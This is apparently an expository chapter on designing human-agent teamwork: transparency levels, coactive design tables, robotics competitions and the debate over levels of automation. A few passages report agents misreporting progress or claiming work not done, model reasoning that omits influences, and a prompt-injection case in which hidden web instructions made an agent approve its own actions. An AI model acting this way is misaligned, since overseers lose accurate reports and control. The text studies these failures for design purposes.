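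A poor display creates the most extra work during an emergency, when people are least able to handle it. Woods and Sarter call this the escalation principle. As trouble grows or events speed up, people have to monitor more, communicate more and switch their attention more often. A display that takes some effort to interpret may be acceptable in cruise but unusable during an engine failure, so designers should test it in the situations that put the most pressure on the crew.

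Two simulator experiments support giving people continuous information about how well automation is performing. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a program that helped them detect and handle icing, and had each pilot fly 28 approaches. Half of the pilots knew only the program's overall reliability. The other half also saw its current confidence level. The second group had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to change a response that wasn't working. They also estimated the program's accuracy better.

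Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow. Drivers who saw a continuous display of the uncertainty in the car's ability to drive itself took control faster when they had to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. The display therefore let them do other things without reducing safety.

These drivers also trusted the car less than the others. The researchers interpreted this as better trust calibration, meaning that people's trust more closely matches how trustworthy the system is. Lower trust is not always better calibrated, but the faster takeovers support their interpretation. Both experiments took place in simulators, where people expect something to go wrong, so drivers on a long, uneventful journey might stop looking at the display.

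### Three levels of transparency

Designers still have to decide what an agent should show when nothing is wrong. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed an answer adapted from the engineer Mica Endsley's description of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is happening, understands what it means, and then projects what will happen next. Their model has three levels of information, one for each of these steps. The table uses an invented delivery robot as its example.

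| Level | What the agent shows | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goals, current actions and plans | Taking the north road to the depot |
| 2 | The reasoning behind them, including the constraints it considered | The south road is shorter, but a bridge on it may be flooded |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain this is | Arrival at 14:10, give or take 15 minutes |

In the aviation cases, pilots lacked information at different levels. After the runway change, they did not know what plan the computer was following, which is level 1 information. When an autopilot silently compensates for icing, pilots may know exactly what it is trying to do but lack the level 3 information that it will soon be unable to do it.

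Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people who managed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. Each participant worked with three versions of the agent, which showed level 1 information, levels 1 and 2, or all three levels. As the agent showed more information, participants performed better and trusted it more, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

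This was encouraging because some earlier studies had found that transparency improved performance and trust calibration but slowed people down and increased their workload. The benefit probably depended on the task. The operators had information that the agent lacked, so they could check its reasoning against what they knew. A person with no independent knowledge would have had less use for the agent's reasoning.

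More information can also do harm. Wright and colleagues (2016) asked people to supervise a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. When people knew little about their surroundings, seeing the agent's reasoning made them less likely to accept its suggestions uncritically. But when further, ambiguous information was added, they became more complacent, performed worse and calibrated their trust less well. Their workload and response times did not reveal the difference, so a designer who measured only those would have missed it.

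*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its predictions, and others could not. Those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suggest that the extra detail overloaded participants.

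That finding shows that transparency can make people better at predicting a machine but worse at catching its errors, although it is supposed to improve both. The statistical model only gave advice, so the result may not apply directly to agents, which also act. Still, a designer who wants people to catch errors should test whether they do, because people could do well on a test of how well they understand the machine and still miss its errors.

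Together, these experiments support showing people information relevant to a decision they have to make, such as an assumption they can check or a limit the agent is approaching. They give much less support to showing all the information an agent has. Chen's levels sort information by type, so designers can't use them to decide how much of each type to include or how to present it.

### Plans, action traces and progress reports

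A language-model agent can describe its plans, actions and reasons in fluent prose, but its user then has to work out what all that information means. Pilots in the 1990s got too little explanation of what their automation was doing, while a person supervising several programming agents can get far more than she has time to read.

Many agents begin by showing a plan for approval. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju studied this arrangement in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) with 248 people, who used language-model agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulated environment, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people took part in carrying it out when necessary. But people easily trusted flawed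 plans that looked plausible.

A plausible plan can fail Woods and Sarter's critical test because it gives the reader something to agree with but doesn't direct her attention to what is missing. A plan to book a flight might list the search, seat choice and payment, and she may approve it without noticing that it has no step for checking whether the ticket is refundable.

A plan can also go out of date while the agent works. Suppose a user tells a programming agent at the start of a long job not to touch the payment code. To save space, the agent later replaces the early part of the conversation with a summary that omits this instruction. The screen still shows the original plan, with each completed step ticked off, so the user has no reason to think anything has changed. The pilots whose altitude limits had disappeared were in much the same position. A transition-oriented display would list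 the instructions the agent still has and mark any it has dropped.

An action trace records everything an agent did, including its commands, messages and results. This is observability in the software engineer's sense, but even experts can struggle to use these traces. Epperson and colleagues interviewed five developers of agent teams for *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), who found it hard to review long conversations between agents and locate where an error began. The researchers then built a tool that gives an overview of the message history and lets a developer go back to an earlier message, edit it and rerun the agents from there. In a study with 14 participants, this ability to go back was important for finding and fixing errors.

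These participants were debugging agents, so they could stop and study the trace. Someone who works alongside an agent needs a shorter account while the job is still going on. Consider three progress reports that a programming agent could give at the same moment:

- "Ran 14 commands and edited 3 files."
- "Working on the login page."
- "Login page finished but not tested, because the test server is down. Changing the customer database next, in about five minutes."

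The first report is accurate but doesn't show how the job is going. The second gives the agent's current activity. The third connects the agent's work to the state of the job, includes a problem the agent has worked around, and gives the user five minutes to object before a change that may be hard to undo. It takes her a few seconds longer to read, which is worthwhile if she might want to stop the change. For a harmless step, the second report would be enough.

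An agent writes its own progress reports, so it may leave out obstacles it knows about or, as in CooperBench, claim work it has not done. Reading the model's reasoning does not fully solve this problem, because written reasoning may omit things that influenced what the model did, as Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

Software outside the agent can supply some of the missing evidence by recording which files changed, which commands failed and which requests a policy blocked, whether or not the agent reports them. A display could then show this record beside the agent's report and highlight any failure the report omits. The record cannot show why the agent made a change or what it will do next, so the user still needs the agent's explanation. Members of the scientific team that Lindley and colleagues studied often lacked such an explanation when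 they took over work done with an agent.

### What the agent must see of the person

People in a joint activity also need to know what their partners have noticed. Klein and his co-authors watched an Army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one of his staff had seen the event, so he did an aide's job and called the staff member to make sure.

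An agent that posts a warning faces the same uncertainty. It may detect that the user opened the message, but that is only the first step of Clark's ladder, and she may have closed it without reading. For an important warning, the agent needs evidence from a higher step, such as an answer that only makes sense if she understood. Asking for this every time would soon become a burden, so the agent should ask only when a misunderstanding would do real damage.

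Cockpit automation has often acted on a person's input without recognizing what the person was trying to do. At Strasbourg, a human colleague might well have questioned a request to descend at 3,300 feet per minute so close to the ground. At Nagoya, the pilots' efforts to continue the landing were strong evidence that they did not want to climb, but the automation kept commanding a climb. Better displays would have given the pilots more information about the automation, but would not have helped it detect their intentions.

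The "Ten Challenges" paper envisioned agents that could grasp the significance of a pause or a sudden increase in pace. Language-model agents can interpret what a user writes far better than the software of 2004 could, but many of them receive little besides the user's messages and files. If she doesn't reply for ten minutes, she may be reading carefully, have left her desk, or think no reply is necessary. An agent that treats her silence as approval will sometimes be wrong. The user could prevent this by saying at the start what silence means, for example that the agent may keep editing files but must wait for an answer before deleting any.

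Giving agents more information about people would reduce some of this uncertainty. A camera could show whether the user is at her desk, and a calendar could show whether she is in a meeting. But many people would object to their software watching them, and a camera that shows a user facing her screen does not show what she has understood.

A less intrusive approach is for the agent to track what it has shown each person. Klein and colleagues write that people predict each other better when they can imagine events from the other person's point of view than when they assume everyone sees events as they do. An agent could do a simple version of this. If it changed its plan at noon and the user has not opened anything since eleven, it should assume she does not know about the change. If her next message is "Go ahead", the agent should tell her what has changed and ask whether she still agrees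 before proceeding.

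## Deriving design requirements from interdependence

Designers have to choose which information and controls a team needs, because an agent that tracked what each person has seen, explained every step and asked about every doubt would take a long time to build and would exhaust its users. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a procedure for choosing. It starts from the ways a person and a machine depend on each other in a particular job and ends with a list of what each must be able to observe, predict and direct.

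They developed it because research on teamwork gave engineers little guidance on what to build. Much of that research lists qualities of good teams, such as clear roles and effective communication, without explaining what a control program or a screen should do to produce them.

### Hard and soft interdependence

The procedure relies on capacity, which covers the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone needs to do an activity competently alone. A robot that fetches drinks has to find the fridge and recognise the right can. It also needs enough battery for the trip, and enough speed if its owner wants the drink within 30 seconds. If it lacks any of these, it depends on others for that task.

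Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage hard or soft dependencies in a joint activity. A dependency is hard if the activity cannot go ahead without the other party, as when a robot that can lift only 50 pounds has to move a heavier box. A dependency is soft if the parties could manage separately but would do better together, as when one colleague tells another that she is running late or that it has started to rain. They observe that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies, but they give no measurements.

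A relationship that meets one need can create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog also needs a way to tell the dog where to go, a need she would not have without the dog. Similarly, if a software agent asks a person to approve risky steps, the agent depends on her being available, and she depends on the agent for enough information to decide.

These relationships also help designers decide what belongs in a team's common ground. Klein and colleagues limited it to what is relevant, but did not specify how a designer should decide what is relevant. In coactive design, a fact is relevant if some relationship between the parties depends on it.

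### Directing and being directed

The "Ten Challenges" paper calls for mutual directability, but its challenge on the subject covers only people changing an agent's course. Johnson and colleagues extend the idea to agents influencing what people do, and they count suggestions, warnings and useful information as direction, as well as commands. For example, a navigation system directs the driver when it reports a closed bridge, even though she is free to ignore it.

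Johnson and colleagues suggest that goal negotiation, another of the ten challenges, is a kind of mutual directability. Suppose a shop's manager asks an agent to reorganise the customer database tonight without closing the website. The agent finds that the change would block new orders for 20 minutes. It could tell her that her two conditions conflict and offer either to close the site briefly at three in the morning or to move the data gradually over a week. She might accept one of these or decide that the change can wait. An agent that could only take orders would have to abandon the task or break one of her conditions.

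Mutual influence does not require equal authority. The manager can let the agent propose a new goal and still keep the decision for herself.

### From a table to a list of requirements

The main tool of coactive design is the interdependence analysis table. A designer uses it in seven steps:

1. Split the task into subtasks.
2. List the capacities that each subtask requires.
3. Set out the possible arrangements of the team, with one party performing each subtask and the others supporting.
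4. Colour each cell to show how well the performer could do the subtask, or how much a supporter could help.
5. Use the colours to find the hard and soft dependencies.
6. For each relationship worth supporting, write down who must observe, predict or direct what.
7. Choose displays, controls and behaviours that meet these requirements, and check how each choice affects the other relationships.

The colours have different meanings for performers and supporters.

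| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help if the subtask is to succeed |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the sixth step with a robot from T. W. Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could avoid obstacles but was not fully reliable at judging whether it could drive through them, so both it and its human supporter get a yellow cell. To help, the person has to see the obstacle, which requires observability. Her judgement has to change what the robot does, which requires directability. She also has to be able to count on the robot to ask before it drives on, which requires predictability.

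Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. The dependency was soft, so the robot could decide for itself if nobody answered in time.

The person in this example needs the picture, but not the robot's wheel speeds or route history. Johnson and colleagues stress that designers should provide enough observability, predictability and directability to support the relationships they have chosen, and that too much information can be as harmful as too little.

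### An illustration: changing a live database

This example and all its ratings are invented. An online shop stores each customer's address as a single line of text and wants to split it into street, city and postcode while the website stays open. A programming agent will do this with the person who maintains the database. The table covers two arrangements, one where the agent performs the work and one where the person does.

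| Subtask | Required capacity | Agent performs | Person supports | Person performs | Agent supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide how to split the addresses | Knowledge of how staff and other programs use them | Orange | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |
| Write a conversion program and test it on a copy | Programming skill and an eye for unusual addresses | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Green |
| Back up the live database | Access to storage | Green | Red | Green | Red |
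| Run the program on the live database | The database password | Red | Orange | Green | Red |
| Watch for errors | Fast reading of logs and knowledge of customers' complaints | Yellow | Yellow | Orange | Orange |

In the top row, the agent can find every program that reads the addresses, but it does not know that warehouse staff type delivery notes on the same line. It needs the person for this, so the dependency is hard. The person knows about the notes, but if she makes the decision instead, she may forget an old program that the agent would find, so the agent's help is a soft dependency.

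In the bottom row, the agent and the person switch positions. The agent can catch most errors alone, though it would not hear customers complaining by phone. The person could not read thousands of log entries a minute, so she could not watch the run without the agent.

Suppose the shop chooses the arrangement in which the agent performs every subtask and the person supports it. The four relationships then lead to these requirements:

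| Relationship | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| She explains how people use the addresses (hard) | She sees the proposed rule and the programs it affects. | She knows that the agent will ask before it writes the program. | She can change the rule. |
| She checks unusual addresses (soft) | She sees the oddest addresses before and after conversion. | She knows when the agent will have them ready. | She can correct a conversion and have the agent repeat the test. |
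| She supplies the password (hard) | She sees the exact commands, the test results and proof of the backup. | She knows how long the run will take, and the agent knows when she is available. | She can refuse or set a time, and the agent can ask her to wait. |
| She passes on complaints (soft) | She sees the progress and the errors so far, and the agent sees the complaints. | She knows what state the database will be in if the run stops halfway. | Either of them can stop the run. |

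The agent can make the backup without help, but its human teammate needs proof that the backup exists, because she should not hand over the password without one. She does not need to see the agent's early drafts or every log entry during the work, but the agent can save them in case someone has to investigate later.

Suppose the shop gets tired of waiting for her and gives the agent the password permanently. This removes a hard dependency, but also the point at which she looked at the commands, the test results and the backup. The agent can now start before she has checked the unusual addresses. The seventh step of the procedure is meant to catch such effects. Johnson and colleagues connect it with the "substitution myth", the mistaken belief that a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest.

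The result depends on the ratings. A designer who wrongly rated the agent green for writing the program would see no reason to have anyone check the unusual addresses. The shop could reduce this risk by running the agent several times on copies of the database before filling in the table, and repeating the tests after a model update. The table also does not determine the best display or control for each requirement, a choice Johnson and colleagues expect to remain "more of an art than a science".

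### The 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas over a network with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross mud, hills and debris, then connect a hose to a spigot and turn on a valve, and finally get into a car, drive it and get out. Each team attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes per attempt.

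Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), where Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich worked, won with 52 of a possible 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology third with 34.

To encourage autonomous designs, DARPA limited how much data teams could exchange with their robots. IHMC accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay involved. IHMC's advantage was completing more of the tasks. It did not have the best score for data use or speed, and its robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's.

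The table helped the team decide where to spend its nine months of preparation. The operator could easily recognise the hose on a screen, so the team wrote no software to recognise it. With a half-second delay, the operator could do almost nothing to keep the robot balanced, so the team put a great deal of work into the walking program. Neither the robot nor the operator was fully reliable at positioning the hand, so the team let both of them do it.

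The operator told the robot where the hose was by dragging a virtual hose onto the image of the real one. If the robot's estimate of its own position became inaccurate, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one, and the operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back. The operator also posed a virtual arm before the real one moved, and the virtual arm turned red if the robot could not reach the position.

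In the hose tasks, the operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands and had to control the joints one at a time for the rest. Without individual joint control, the team would have failed three of the five runs. A designer who looked only at how often the operator used each control might have removed joint control.

### Three versions of a script

IHMC also tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose with a script, a recorded sequence of movements that the robot could replay. The team went through three versions.

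1. The robot replayed the whole script without stopping. It could not tell whether it had grasped the hose, and the operator had no chance to check. The script failed often.
2. The robot replayed one step at a time and showed the operator each movement before making it. The operator could now check the grasp, but if the hand was in the wrong place, the team had to abandon the script and record another.
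3. The operator could change, repeat or skip any step.

The second version made the robot's actions observable and predictable, and the third also made them directable. Johnson and colleagues do not report success rates for the earlier versions, so readers cannot calculate how much each change helped.

With the final version, the team used about ten scripts in each of the five hose runs, 50 in all, and half ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused the scripts nine times and corrected them seven times. Even with this help, eight scripts failed to produce the intended result, but the team recovered each time by retrying, adjusting or using another approach.

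Recovery mattered so much because a run of ten scripts would probably fail without it. As a rough estimate, if 84% of scripts succeed, each failure is independent and a single failure ends the run, the chance of success is only about 17% (0.84¹⁰).

### What the win can prove

The hose figures show that the operator used the opportunities to intervene and that the team recovered from failures. The final scores are weaker evidence for coactive design, because the teams also differed in their programmers, operators and walking software. Johnson and colleagues do not describe how the other teams divided the work, so some may also have kept an operator closely involved.

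IHMC's researchers explained their victory with a method they had invented. A team that used it and finished twentieth would have been less likely to publish an account. Johnson and colleagues also accept that a creative designer could have designed the same displays and controls without the method. A fairer test would give several teams the same robot and task and teach the method to only half of them.

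The DARPA Robotics Challenge continued with physical robots and ended with finals in 2015. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* reports that IHMC used the table extensively in the competition, including for walking over rough terrain. Many tasks, such as getting out of the car, consisted of prepared movements that an operator started one by one. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the team inspected a preview of these movements first, because a fall would have lost the competition. Neither source compares teams that used the method with teams that did not.

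Calvert's dissertation describes a later IHMC system for humanoid robots, also built on coactive design. An operator assembles a behaviour from small actions, such as moving an arm or taking a step, and can inspect and edit it while the system runs. In 2026, a robot named Alex walked up to a push door and opened it 11 times in a row, and did the same with a pull door 12 times in a row. Another robot, already standing at a door, opened it 32 times in a row. An expert could create a new door behaviour in under two hours of active work.

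The robots made these repeated runs by themselves, but they and the operator still depend on each other. In 2013, the operator corrected scripts during the task, but with the newer system much of the joint work happens beforehand, when the operator builds and repairs the behaviour.

Calvert wants the system to be "maximally observable, predictable, and directable", whereas Johnson and colleagues recommended sufficiency. The difference may reflect who uses the system. Someone who builds and debugs behaviours cannot know in advance which detail will explain a failure, while someone who works beside a finished robot has less time to look and fewer decisions to make. Calvert also notes that engineers may need different data to study a failure afterwards than to supervise a live run.

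The new results do not isolate the effect of coactive design either. IHMC's robots, cameras and control software all changed over the decade, and Calvert compared the system with other laboratories' published results without rerunning their systems.

### Shared plans and approvals in Magentic-UI

Language-model agents can meet many of the same requirements with a plan that both the user and the agents can edit. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and works with files. Its lead agent directs several specialised agents and can also assign steps to the user, whom the software represents as another team member.

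The agent first writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the list or ask for changes, and the agent starts work only when she accepts it. While it works, she can pause it, use its web browser herself and then hand back control. The agent can ask her for help, but it is instructed to try other ways first.

The software also checks each action before the agent takes it. Developers have marked every type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling down a page never does. A click might be harmless or might buy something, so a language model decides whether it needs approval.

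Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, the set of web and file tasks that Rabanser and colleagues also used. Running on GPT-4o without a user, the system answered 30.3% correctly. The score rose to 51.9% when a second copy of GPT-4o played a user who had a human-written plan for each question. The system asked this simulated user for help in only 10% of tasks.

Some of the improvement came from the simulated user, which gave its own answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent failed to give one. It also sometimes revealed the correct answer by accident. Mozannar and colleagues consider the result a lower bound on the value of human help, since a real person can step in at any time. But a real person can also be busy, miss a request or misunderstand it.

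They also watched 12 people use the system. Participants liked being able to edit the plan, and several wanted approvals for serious actions such as payments. Half of them thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Some had to approve a change they had just asked for, and four wanted an option besides approving or refusing. The agent sometimes did more than a step's description implied, which made the plan a less reliable guide to its actions. The researchers did not measure whether the system saved anyone time.

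The system must also prevent the agent from approving its own actions. Magentic-UI resisted all 24 attacks that researchers tried with its normal protections on. When they switched those protections off, hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent log in to its own control screen and approve its own actions.

People missed mistakes even with a shared plan, a live view and approvals. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of three tasks that people did with Magentic-UI. The person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 calculations of the savings from aquarium passes. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and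 when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

These results matter for the ratings in an interdependence table. A designer may colour a supporter yellow because a person could catch the agent's mistakes, but the agent becomes more reliable only if that person does catch them. The studies were small, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

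Later work gives users finer control over the plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that draws the plan as a diagram, with a box for each subtask and lines for the data that passes between them. The user can edit the boxes, comment on the whole plan, or select one part and comment on that. When the user comments on a selected part, the model rewrites only that part, so the user can predict which steps will stay the same. However, the model receives only that part and its connections, so it may miss a conflict elsewhere in the plan. A study of 13 volunteers from an industry research laboratory compared the prototype with a simpler version and found that people combined the different ways of editing and traded effort against control and risk.

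Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* page describes a version that runs smaller models on consumer hardware and can monitor something over a long period. This version keeps the shared plan, the approvals and the user's ability to take over.

### Can interdependence replace an agreement?

Klein and colleagues based the duties to be predictable and visible partly on the parties' commitment to work together. Coactive design reaches similar requirements without asking whether anyone has agreed to anything:

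1. An activity needs something that one party can provide to another, or would go better with it.
2. The parties can make use of this only if they can see certain things, anticipate certain actions and influence one another in certain ways.
3. Anyone who wants the activity to succeed in this way therefore has a reason to make those things possible.

The conclusion applies only to designers who want the activity to succeed, but that is enough to justify a specification. A guide dog has made no agreement with its owner, but their work still requires a harness that lets the owner feel the dog's movements and commands that the dog can follow. An engineer can likewise specify a programming agent's displays because the work requires them, even if the agent has made no agreement.

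Dependence creates a design requirement only when there is a joint activity with a purpose. Johnson and colleagues compare interdependence to a railway engine and a cargo car. The car needs the engine to move it, but the engine needs the car only because someone, such as the railway company, wants to transport cargo.

Without the agreement, the table shows whose help would be useful but not how much help anyone should have to give. At the software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, reviewers could make their colleagues' changes more reliable, so the table would give them a yellow cell, but that cell doesn't limit how many changes they have to read. The Basic Compact does set a limit, since it requires each party to do its share and help keep the total effort down. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their paper does not directly address coordination overhead, though they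 expect the analysis to direct attention to where it will help most.

A specification also covers only the relationships that its designers foresaw and chose to support. If they left out a soft dependency, an agent could notice that its user was about to make a mistake, say nothing, and still meet every requirement. A partner bound by the Compact would have to warn the user even if nobody had anticipated the situation.

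Interdependence also does not explain why someone is entitled to complain. If a chatbot fails to send a reminder, designers can use the table to identify the missing scheduler as a design fault. But if the chatbot told the user it would remind her, she also has a grievance based on that assurance.

Designers can get some of the benefits of an agreement by telling users which behaviour they can rely on and testing that the agent behaves that way. In the database example, the shop could guarantee that the agent will report any failed conversion within a minute, and have separate software raise an alarm if the agent stops responding. The person could then treat a few quiet minutes as evidence that the work was going well, as Bob can when Alice has promised to speak up.

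## Comparison with designs centred on machine autonomy

Coactive design starts from what a person and a machine need from each other. Many engineers instead start from what the machine can do alone and add interaction with people where it falls short, an approach that Johnson and colleagues call autonomy-centred. The label comes from critics, and the methods they group under it vary in how much they take people into account.

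### From Fitts's list to adjustable autonomy

The oldest of these methods is function allocation, which assigns each part of a job to whoever does it better. In 1951, a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up a list for this purpose in a report on air traffic control. They considered people better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines better at applying force precisely, repeating routine work and doing many things at once.

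Parts of the list are out of date, since language-model agents can now recognise patterns and improvise, but designers can update it. The harder problems are that the better performer may change from one moment to the next and that people and machines often share a function.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT took another approach in 1978, after studying remotely operated underwater robots. Nobody could then build a robot that would do such work entirely by itself. They suggested that a person should assign tasks to the machine and monitor it, an arrangement called supervisory control. They also described ten levels of automation, so that designers could get some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine. Later writers usually give a shortened version:

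| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
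| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each. They recommended judging a design first by its effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of unpractised skills, and then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the harm a wrong action could do. Used this way, the model does not require designers to automate as much as possible.

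With adjustable autonomy, a machine's level of autonomy can change during the work. A drone might fly itself while its operator is busy and hand back control when she is free, and either of them can start the change. Johnson and colleagues group mixed-initiative systems, such as Horvitz's email assistant, with these designs because they too mostly determine who should act. *Increasing Robot Autonomy Effectively Using the Science of Teams* points out that adaptive systems often reassign whole tasks between the robot and the person as the situation changes. This is less useful when both have to work on the same task at once.

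### Choosing a level for one task

Suppose a company receives 200 invoices a day. An agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order, decides whether to pay it and, if so, sends the money. The manager is happy to let the agent read and compare by itself, but she has to choose how much autonomy to give it in deciding and paying.

Each day, the agent wrongly decides to pay two invoices. A clerk takes half a minute to check an invoice and catches three-quarters of the mistakes in those she checks. At level 5, she checks all 200 invoices. At level 6, she has an hour to veto each payment and checks only the 40 invoices that look unusual, which contain half the mistakes. At level 7, she checks none. The last three columns show her checking time plus the time spent recovering wrong payments.

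| Level | Minutes of checking | Wrong payments per day | Total if recovery takes 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.5 | 105 | 125 | 200 |
| 6 | 20 | 1.25 | 32.5 | 82.5 | 270 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 100 | 400 |

The manager should choose level 7 if recovering a wrong payment takes 10 minutes, level 6 if it takes 50 minutes, and level 5 if it takes 200 minutes. This is a reasonable way to decide, and the scale gives her clear options.

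Level 6 still leaves many design decisions to whoever builds the system. The clerk needs a display that marks unusual invoices. Without one, if she checks 40 invoices at random, she catches only 0.3 mistakes a day. At 50 minutes per recovery, the total time rises from 82.5 minutes to 105, and the company would do better to let the agent pay without any check.

The level also doesn't determine what happens to payments while the clerk is at lunch, or whether her veto affects later invoices from the same supplier. If the warehouse tells her that a delivery arrived broken, she needs a way to tell the agent. In 2011, Johnson and colleagues found a similar gap in Sheridan and Verplank's fuller description of level 6. The computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the listed functions don't include a way to stop the action.

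Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation for a single decision, not a whole job. They also predicted that people and computers would need better ways to interact as machines improved. Sheridan later remarked that readers had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

### The substitution myth and the case against levels

The invoice calculation is based on the assumption that only the amount of the clerk's work changes between levels, which is an instance of the substitution myth. A clerk who compares every invoice with its order gradually learns which suppliers overcharge. Once the agent does the comparing, she stops learning this and may become worse at spotting the unusual invoices she is supposed to catch at level 6.

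Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) develop the criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They reject the ideas that autonomy is a single property, that it comes in ordered levels, and that engineers can add it to a system like a component. They also deny that any system is autonomous outside the conditions it was built for. A household thermostat, for example, runs itself well indoors but would be useless outdoors in Antarctica. Finally, they reject the beliefs that full autonomy removes the need for collaboration, that machines simply replace or multiply human ability, and that full autonomy is always desirable.

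The invoices illustrate their argument against ordered levels. An agent that shows the clerk three possible responses to a disputed invoice has already made much of the decision if she has no other way of knowing the options. Yet it seems less autonomous than one that picks a response and asks for approval. The scale also mixes different kinds of activity. Choosing a payment is part of the task, while informing the clerk is part of working with her, and a system may do one well and the other badly.

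Bradshaw and colleagues also compare the promised benefits of automation with what they regard as actual experience. They say automation gives people more activities to keep track of, although it was meant to free their attention, and requires them to learn how the machine behaves, although it was meant to reduce what they need to know. When automation does save effort, organisations tend to use the saving to demand more work, as the technology chief did when he told his engineers to double their output with AI. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel called this pattern the law of stretched systems.

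This comparison lists what can go wrong with automation but does not measure how often it does, or how large the benefits are when automation works. It is strong evidence that adding a machine can change the rest of the job, but much weaker evidence that people would have been better off without it.

In the US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the task force's co-chairs had already called studies of levels of autonomy "counter-productive" because the studies concentrated on the computer instead of its collaboration with the operator. The levels also wrongly implied that a vehicle could operate at one level for a whole mission. The task force proposed that designers decide how to divide thinking and responsibility for each phase of a mission and each rank of the people involved.

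The same task force thought the military was using too little autonomy. It said automated take-off and landing, route planning, and automatic return to base after a loss of communications were proven and should be used more widely. It blamed the slow adoption on poor design, hurried deployment and operators' lack of trust, among other things. Its criticism of levels of autonomy is therefore compatible with wanting machines to do more by themselves.

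### Replies from researchers who use levels

In a paper for the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, David Kaber, an engineer who had worked on levels of automation for years, reopened the debate among people who use them. He wanted to repair the scales, though he questioned assumptions behind them. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) summarises his proposal as adding descriptions of how people respond at each level, and he used the scale for self-driving cars as an example. With the invoices, this would mean recording how carefully clerks check at level 6 before recommending that level.

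Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered that the framework rests on a model of trade-offs, which researchers could simplify or extend to meet some of Kaber's concerns. Mica Endsley defended levels more firmly in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018). Her *Situation awareness and the future of automation* presents the level as one of several design choices, alongside which functions to automate and when. On this view, a level is only part of a specification, so it need not specify the display.

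Jamieson and Skraaning suggested "throwing the baby out with the bathwater" in the subtitle of *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They doubted that the levels of automation framework predicts human performance well enough to guide design, or that the existing data support decisions about complex workplaces.

Defenders of levels of automation have a good answer to the complaint that levels are incomplete, but their answer to Jamieson and Skraaning depends on evidence. If choosing a level helps designers predict how well people will perform, it is worth choosing carefully, even though other design decisions remain.

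### Routine performance and performance after a failure

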